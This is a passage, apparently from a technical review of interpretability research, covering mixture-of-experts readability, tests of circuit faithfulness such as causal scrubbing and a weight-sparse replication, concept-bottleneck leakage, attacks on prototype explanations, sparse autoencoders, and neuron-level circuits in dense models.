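In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 existing language models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept, such as a part of speech or a kind of computer code, from the activations of a chosen number of neurons. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron is close to a detector for the concept. Across 58 concepts, single-neuron probes worked better in experts than in dense models. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time tended to do best. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts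 for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

This comparison controls for less than the experiments above because Herbst and colleagues used models that different teams had already trained, though they matched most of them by the number of parameters active on each token. In one check, a model with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion clearly beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size alone doesn't explain the result. However, the probes for each expert used only tokens that the router had sent to it. If those tokens are mostly mathematical formulas, a neuron in that expert only has to distinguish one kind of formula from another, while a neuron in a dense layer has to distinguish among all kinds of text. The router's sorting of tokens may therefore account for some of the clarity.

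In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observe that wide networks with sparse activations tend to have more readable neurons. They use a mixture of experts to keep the computation for such a network manageable. On chess and ordinary text, they report performance comparable to dense models, better text prediction than GPT-2, and higher interpretability than sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features.

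*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses far more experts, with 262,144 in each layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so it splits each expert into two halves and stores 512 versions of each half. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts. The experts are therefore not independent, since each stored half belongs to 512 of them.

Park and colleagues trained dense models on the same amount of text for comparison. The table gives average scores on eight language tests, given without worked examples, for the better of two versions of Monet.

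| Dense model | Score | Monet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 0.463 | 850 million parameters | 0.453 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.484 | 1.4 billion | 0.478 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.520 | 4.1 billion | 0.511 |

Monet scores slightly lower than the dense model at every size, despite having a few more parameters. The drop can be larger when a finished model has to run on the output of sparse autoencoders. When Park and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs of Gemma 2, a dense model from Google, with autoencoder outputs, its average score fell from 0.571 to 0.473. Researchers can avoid this drop by studying the autoencoder's features and leaving the original model as it is.

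Park and colleagues also report that they could remove knowledge of a subject, or reduce toxic output, by switching off groups of experts, without harming general performance. This suggests that related knowledge is grouped in particular experts. The labels given to individual experts are less certain. One expert that they label "Chemical Compounds" responds to SO₂ and CCl₄, but also to "Formula F2" in a passage about nutrition, where F2 seems to be the name of a recipe. "A letter followed by a number" might be a better label for that expert.

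## Tests of whether the extracted path is the one the network uses

Weight-sparse models give smaller circuits, but a circuit explains a model only if the model uses that circuit. The usual search looks for a small set of parts that does well on a task, and it can find one even when the full network does the task differently or doesn't do it at all.

### How a small circuit can be wrong

Suppose five units contribute to a model's score for the right answer:

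| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +4 | +3 | −3 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

The contributions of A, C, D and E add up to zero, so a search can switch off all four and get exactly the model's score from a circuit containing only B. But A contributes more than B. On another input, where A contributes only +1, the model's score falls to 0 while the circuit still gives +3.

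Unit B passes both standard tests on the original input. It is sufficient because it alone gives the full score of 3, and necessary because the score falls to 0 without it. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it passes both tests, but warn that parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

Real circuits can also pass one test and fail the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons each gave the expected word, on average, 1.01 times its probability in the full model. Removing them cut the word's probability to a median of 12% of its normal value. For some prompts, though, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it from the full model left the prediction largely intact. The model apparently had other routes to the same word, so a diagram of one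 route would be correct but incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test, which also changes activations inside the circuit. The researcher first states what each part represents. A program then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from the inputs that should make no difference if the statement is true. For example, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, if a part is supposed to detect even numbers, the program can replace its activation on one even number with its activation on another.

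Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher claims that unit A checks the first number and unit B checks the second. On the input (5, 2, 7), a test of this claim may replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both cases. If A actually responds only to numbers above 6, the swap switches it on and may change the answer, which exposes the mistake. The test can replace activations that the researcher calls irrelevant with their values on any input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this kind of test intervenes on every connection in the network, including those in the circuit.

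Redwood Research prefers to replace the activation of part of a network with one that the part produces on another input, rather than with zero or an average, which the model may never encounter in normal use. The swap removes only the activation's link to the current input.

One test of the method used a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On the scale used, 100% is the unmodified model's performance and 0% is its performance when the right answers are shuffled. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but an explanation that combined all their claims recovered only 72%. More specific claims allow more swaps, which makes errors in them easier to detect.

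The team also tested the standard example of a readable circuit, the two heads that continue repeated sequences such as A B C A B. The simple account of this circuit recovered only 35% of the performance on ordinary web text where repetition is often a useful clue. They raised this to 86% by letting information take extra routes, for example allowing the second head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one. The simple account is therefore a rather incomplete description of what those heads do.

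Causal scrubbing can miss mistakes too. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation may pass even if it ignores parts of the network that inhibit the main mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three formal tests. Even so, Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by its standards. In their early experiments, meeting just one of its two conditions was much harder than passing mean ablation, the test they used.

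One of the Redwood researchers later wrote, in a review posted under the original article, that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and that this work's results had helped persuade the team to leave interpretability. The researcher recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks instead.

### A replication of weight-sparse training

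A participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, J. Drori, repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues and then checked the circuits. As *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes, Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on simple stories. Each had two layers, and the sparse ones had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. Drori looked for circuits for three tasks:

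- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun should match the first name
- choosing a question mark or a full stop

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task performance. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was less than on the pronoun tasks. The circuits also looked readable.

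Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. For example, "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was at least harder to find. But the full model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the circuit can't explain how the model follows it.

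Similar searches have found good image classifiers inside networks with random weights, which was one reason for Drori's suspicion. A researcher who has only the result of a search doesn't know whether the network uses the extracted path or the search found one that works by chance. A reader objected that a screw's shape reveals its purpose even though a search through enough random scraps of metal would eventually turn up a usable screw, but this assumes the researcher already knows the object is a screw.

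Some circuits for the sensible tasks were wrong as well. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of the parts that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name, but the full model does.

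Other nodes changed meaning. One responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. In the circuit, another distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them. Removing parts of a network changes the inputs to the remaining parts, which may then compute something different.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a more extreme case in GPT-2. Researchers had identified 26 attention heads that help the model choose between two names. After Faumi removed 30% of the MLP neurons, all 26 heads were still in place, but the heads that normally promote the right name now worked against it. The model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. Faumi was pruning the model, not looking for a circuit, but the result shows that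 someone who knows which parts are involved may still know little about what they do.

Drori's last test asked whether circuits behave like the full model on slightly different prompts. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules work equally well on those:

- use the pronoun that matches the first name
- use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name

A model could choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that doesn't match the second's. These two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time with mixed-gender names and 81% of the time with same-gender names, so it must mostly use the first rule.

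Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the mixed names. Many of these were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, because the search had found only the rule about the second name. Someone who used one of them to explain the model would expect it to fail where it usually succeeds. Which rule the search finds depends partly on the random starting point.

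### The part played by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can make a small circuit look more powerful than it is. Drori found that removing parts of a model shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges what is left more than usual.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right word. Together they add 10, which becomes 1 if the normalisation divides by 10. A search then keeps one of these nodes and removes most of the stream. If the normalisation now divides by only 0.5, the result is again 1, so the node seems to supply all of the signal, although it supplied only 5% in the full network.

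Researchers can prevent this by recording the divisor in the full model and using it in the circuit. In the example, the single node would then give 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, and the search would have to keep more nodes. Drori found that fixing the divisor made circuits much larger at the same task performance.

Fixing the divisor did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On names of the same gender, circuits found with a fixed divisor did better in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. The search settings may have happened to suit one case better than the other, because Drori tuned them once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs.

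### Whether to blame the search or the sparse model

Drori blames the search, and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. A sparse model may have a readable circuit even if the search returns one that describes the model wrongly. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search so that the circuits it finds score well on that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

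This seems right, but it casts some doubt on the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues reported, because they measured it with the same kind of search. Their bracket circuit is better supported, since it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes on long lists. The two studies also treated removed nodes differently, which is an important choice. Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but with averages even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

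Faithfulness is hard to measure. Drori ranked nodes by how much removing each one hurt the model's performance, and found that the circuits contained few of the top 20. However, many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and seemed to do little more than keep activations in their normal range, so a circuit might reasonably leave them out.

A commenter on the replication, who works on splitting models into components, reported similar problems. The commenter wrote that a search with enough nodes to choose from can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposed removing a random selection of the nodes outside the circuit, or having an adversary choose the selection that does the most harm, instead of removing them all at once.

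The five units from the start of this section show why this could work. If the circuit is B alone, an adversary can remove A and E but leave C and D in place, so the score becomes 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 and the circuit fails. The commenter adds that an adversary with too much freedom can also break good circuits by exploiting noise, so it should have to choose once for a whole batch of inputs.

Paths traced through dense models can also differ from the ones the models use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a tool that replaces a model's layers with more readable substitutes. In a small logical model whose workings were known, the substitutes could replace a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The outputs still matched the model's, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

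### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual MLP weights rather than search for circuits. They test whether a short rule can describe the places where a single weight matters. A language model writes the rules and is given eight tokens of context on each side of those places. Each rule is a short piece of Python code, such as a check for whether the current word is "import" or "from". They collect 100 candidate rules for each weight and keep the best one.

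They score each rule with two numbers. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss with the weight deleted − normal loss)

The inverse is the same calculation for the places where the rule does not apply. The score combines the two:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

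Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000 and deleting the weight raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, for a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0008, for an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that picked 40% of positions at random would score about 0.4. Rules can cover at most half of all positions, so a random rule would score at most about 0.5.

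The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that pass. To pass the strictest test, a rule must have a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
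| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which Drori had trained on the same text. The sparse model has about twice the dense model's share of explainable weights on one new sample, and about six times the share on the strictest test. The gap is wider on the strictest test because most of the dense model's apparent successes depended on which text the researchers happened to use. The sparse models also came out ahead with each of the four language models used to write the rules, although the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which one was used.

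Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules can't express. For example, a short program that uses only nearby tokens can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use any of the previous eight tokens. Deleting weights one at a time could also hide the importance of weights that can compensate for each other.

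The successful rules often give more detail than a label for a whole neuron would. In the Python model, one neuron responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter mainly for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. In the story model, a neuron that responds to speech verbs such as "whispered" also has weights that lower its activation for "thought" and "believed". "Speech verbs" is a fair label for the neuron's output, but it leaves out how its weights separate verbs of speaking from verbs of thinking.

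### Concepts that carry hidden information

Concept bottleneck models have named steps, so nobody has to search for the path. But a concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, a problem researchers call leakage. In the knee x-ray model, for example, 0.91 and 0.97 would both mean "bone spurs present", but training could make the network use 0.91 for mild arthritis and 0.97 for severe.

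In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed it by training x-ray models with only one concept each and comparing them with a model that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the grade for one of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
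|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept predicts the grade almost as well as ten do, and far better than that concept's true value does. The model's value for the concept must therefore contain information about the grade that is unrelated to the concept's label. Joint training encourages this because it also rewards a good final answer.

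Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped the pixels that influenced each concept in the bird model. The wing-pattern concept depended on the whole bird, and the leg-colour concept did not depend on the leg. The same happened with independent training. The maps are weaker evidence than the table because the researchers suspect that such maps may not suit these models.

Training the concepts separately reduces the incentive to leak, but it doesn't remove leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a network learned two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from data with no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no. A second network then learned to tell whether each digit was odd or even from only the two concept values. Without leakage it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

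The concept values depend on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, which varies from digit to digit. The second network learned to use these differences. A person reading the finished model would see it use "is a 4" and "is a 5" to decide whether a digit is odd or even, for images that show neither a 4 nor a 5.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent facts are true, then gave a model only two of the facts as concepts. When these two disagree, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. An ordinary network given the true values of the two facts ranked a random yes case above a random no case 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained concept model reached 99.9%, so its two concept values must have contained information about the third fact. Adding an unnamed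 unit for the missing fact did not reliably help, because that unit often stored something else.

Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct the model. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode some information about spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase that information.

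### Measuring leakage, and whether to remove it

Parisini and colleagues use two scores to measure how much more a predicted concept reveals than its true value would, one for the answer and one for other concepts. They found that these scores predict well how models respond to corrections. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares simple classifiers trained on the predicted concepts with ones trained on the true concepts, and counts any extra accuracy from the predicted concepts as leakage.

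A low leakage score, however, does not show that a network uses its concepts. When *Measuring What Matters* applied the scores of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, one scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, while the others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The low-scoring design predicts its answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts, which is why the concepts leak almost nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds that concepts can be unfaithful without any leakage, and that a model can exploit leaked information even when its concepts are faithful.

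One way to address leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before using it. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models of this kind as free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about handwritten digits. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead tries to limit each concept's representation to the information needed for that concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts can influence each other and the answer.

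*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather keep the extra information separate from the concepts and add a training term that measures the error in the model's answer after every concept is set to its true value. This term trains the model to make good use of corrections.

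On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model trained this way with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without those units. It predicted the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 without the extra training term.

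This is a good argument that leakage need not ruin corrections, but a less convincing one that the model is just as easy to explain. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't contain. A user can understand and correct part of each answer, but the unnamed units leave the rest unexplained.

### Prototypes that match for unexpected reasons

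ProtoPNet explains its answer by showing a piece of a training photograph that resembles a piece of the new one. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the pieces the network scores as similar also look similar to people. They took photographs of birds in which the network had correctly matched a head to a prototype of a head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make the network match the prototype to a different part of the photograph.

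People can't see the changes to the photographs, but in one example they led the network to match the prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. The network still named the right species in all the altered photographs, so checking only its answers would have missed the problem.

Such changes don't occur by accident, so Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained new networks on the mixed collection. When they later showed these networks uncompressed photographs of those 100 species, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy also fell, although the pictures look almost the same to a person. The networks had learned to use traces of compression as evidence for a species, but their explanations still showed only a matching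 part of a bird.

This could easily happen in a hospital, where pictures from different clinics may come from different machines. A doctor would also find a strange match in a scan harder to notice than a head matched to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. They call for caution, but accept that the explanations usually make sense.

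The highlighted region can also be misleading because each cell in the network's grid draws on a much larger part of the photograph. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this by changing only pixels outside the highlighted region. It measures how far the region moves, how much its similarity to the prototype drops, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake that prototype. If the match depended only on the highlighted wing, all three measurements should be zero.

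Someone with full access to a network can also tamper with its explanations. *Birds look like cars* (2025) exploits the step that ties each prototype to a piece of a training photograph. It substitutes unrelated pictures, so users can no longer learn anything useful from the prototypes.

Some prototypes are confusing because they respond to several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits these prototypes after users help identify them. In artificial pictures of birds, it separated a mixed prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone. This gives the user clearer examples, but a prototype with a clear label could still respond to compression or to pixels elsewhere in the picture.

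## Inspections of ordinary dense networks

The extra computing that weight-sparse networks need is much easier to justify if people can't read dense networks as they are, because even a modest gain in readability would then be valuable. From about 2023, most researchers who traced detailed paths through dense language models assumed that single neurons were unreadable and worked with a learned substitute instead. In 2026 several groups studied the neurons again and found them more readable than earlier work had suggested.

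### Tracing through a learned substitute

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as a few active features from a large dictionary. It computes

features = ReLU(W × (x − b) + c)

reconstruction = b + sum over features of (feature's value × feature's direction)

where W, b, c and the directions are numbers that training adjusts. Training rewards a reconstruction close to x and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

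The triangle from the theory of superposition shows how an autoencoder can help. Three patterns share two units, and the second pattern sets them to (−1/2, √3/2). An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the three directions (with b and c at zero) turns that pair into feature 2 at strength 1 and leaves the other features off. A reader then sees "pattern 2" instead of two ambiguous numbers. But when patterns 1 and 2 occur together, the same autoencoder gives each a strength of 1/2, so it reconstructs only half of the original and the other half is reconstruction error.

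A transcoder approximates an MLP layer's computation, so its features can replace the layer's neurons in an activation path. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how one prompt leads to one output:

1. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, and add an error node wherever the features miss part of a layer's output.
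2. They hold the attention pattern and the normalisation at their values for the prompt, so that each feature's input becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
3. They draw an edge for each contribution and delete the weak ones.
4. They label the remaining features, group similar ones, and check the story by changing features in the original model.

Suppose a feature for Texas receives a total input of 5, with 3 from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and 1 from error nodes. The graph then explains four fifths of the input, and nobody can say what the fifth from error nodes represents.

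The method has found intermediate steps that a model never writes down. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it was using the state to work out the capital.

### Two objections to the substitute

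An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be large. Bushnaq complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This error came from one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several.

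He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but the first undoes far more training, since models improve more slowly as their loss falls. Leo Gao, who later worked on weight-sparse transformers, broadly agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss into computing is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. The drop in Gemma 2's test scores that Park and colleagues found suggests that the problem persisted in 2025.

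A second objection concerns the scores researchers use to judge features. In a common test, a language model describes a feature from examples and then predicts where the feature will be active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran this kind of test on transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as well as those from trained models.

A random network still gives the word "cat" different activations from the word "dog", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" in a network that has learned nothing. A good score therefore shows that a feature matches something in the text, which may have little to do with what the network learned to compute. This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment because it changed the model's answer in a way that a random network could not have reproduced.

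### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether tracing needs a substitute at all. They suspected that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons by using an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream, which a second set of weights produces by mixing the neurons' activations together. The activations before this mixing are a better candidate, because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

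In many recent models these neurons have two inputs instead of one. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to its input z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. A positive gate scales the up value without changing its sign, so a gated neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

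| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does". The measure is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

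They judge a circuit with two numbers. In the formulas, "baseline" is the measure when all the candidate nodes sit at their averages:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

completeness = (model without the circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one. The gap is 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the model without the circuit, and the baseline is 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means that little of what helps the model choose the right verb lies outside the circuit.

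To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues estimate how much each one contributes to the preference for the right verb:

contribution = change in activation × slope

The change is the difference between the neuron's activation on "The parents" and on "The parent". The slope is how much the preference changes per unit of activation, for a small increase in activation. If a neuron's activation goes from 1 to 3 and the slope is 0.5, its estimated contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. They compute this for every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, keep the neurons with the largest contributions, and test the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

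Slopes in a deep network are unreliable because they can change considerably over a short distance. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds attention patterns, normalisation and the curved part of SiLU at their values for the prompt, leaving mostly sums and products.

RelP also halves the slopes through a product, because otherwise the product would be counted twice. For example, if the gate contributes 2 and the up value 3, the result is 6. Multiplying each by its own slope gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the up value, or 12 in total. Halving the slopes brings the total back to 6. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, whereas integrated gradients needed ten. The approximation affects only which neurons are chosen, since the final tests run on the original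 model.

Using activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP removed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 at every token position. The autoencoder features didn't give smaller circuits, and they introduced reconstruction errors that the neurons don't have.

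Results on Gemma 2 supported the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment about cities, states and capitals in a version of Llama. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. So the best-known success of attribution graphs does not depend on a substitute.

The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, though. The attention heads, which have to carry the subject's number to the verb's position, presumably kept working throughout. The new sentence pairs also came from the same templates as the old ones. Drori's sparse circuits also did well on new sentences from the same templates, but failed when both names had the same gender. Still, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by contribution instead of searching for the best-performing combination, which makes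 it less likely that the circuit works because of chance cancellation.

### Cammarata's claim about "one main job"

A small circuit may still consist of unreadable neurons. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, argues that most neurons are readable. He offers this as a working hypothesis in an October 2026 essay, which draws on preliminary audits of Alibaba's dense model Qwen3-32B.

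The audits count poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has a positive pole and a negative one, which may respond to different things. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Results in 2023 were very different. Anthropic researchers studied a small one-layer model and scored its neurons out of 14 for how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron scored 0. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

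Some of the change must also come from how one defines a single job. One neuron in the essay responds to Donald Trump when strongly active, and to MAGA hats and people around Trump when weakly active. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge might say that each neuron has several jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing, and he doesn't think the exact figure matters much. From strong activations in smaller samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

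Apparent extra jobs can also be mistakes by the tool. Some of the Titanic neuron's jobs seemed unrelated because the tool considered only the words before each activation. A closer look showed that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the trained neuron, but each step is reasonable.

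If neurons grow by branching, a neuron's patterns should usually be closely related, so someone trying to explain the neuron can use one pattern as a guide to where to look for the others. Under superposition, by contrast, knowing one pattern gives almost no clue to the others.

### The cat, the car and the last layer

The most famous mixed neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers used it for years as the standard example of a polysemantic unit. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

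If that is right, the neuron responds to one shape, and the mistake was to describe it with the names of objects. The new description is also easy to test. Other V shapes should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V covered should not. But it explains less of the classification than "cat detector" would have. The V neuron can't tell cats from cars by itself, so a person would have to follow several other neurons to see how the network does it.

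Cammarata withdraws another standard example. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and colleagues published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron uses that combination. He says he has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

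Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata trained versions of the model with architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the new versions, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many specific cars. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated things, since the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

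The changes that made the last layer readable were ordinary improvements made for other reasons, so in this case readable units came with a network that learns better. Leavitt and Morcos had found that rewarding units for responding selectively to single categories reduced accuracy, but they forced one kind of readable unit on a network, while Cammarata's networks developed readable units without that constraint.

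However, image models are a favourable case. A person can easily recognise a neuron for a kind of car, while a neuron in a language model may respond to a grammatical situation that has no everyday name. Like Frankle and Bau's judgement about pruned networks, the judgement that nearly every neuron in the layer is easy to interpret is about labels, and it gives little information about the connections between the neurons.

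DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks and measured how much performance fell. Neurons that people could easily interpret were no more important than confusing ones. That result comes from an older generation of networks, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2% to 4% of poles nobody understands are unimportant.

### Descriptions that predict a neuron's activation

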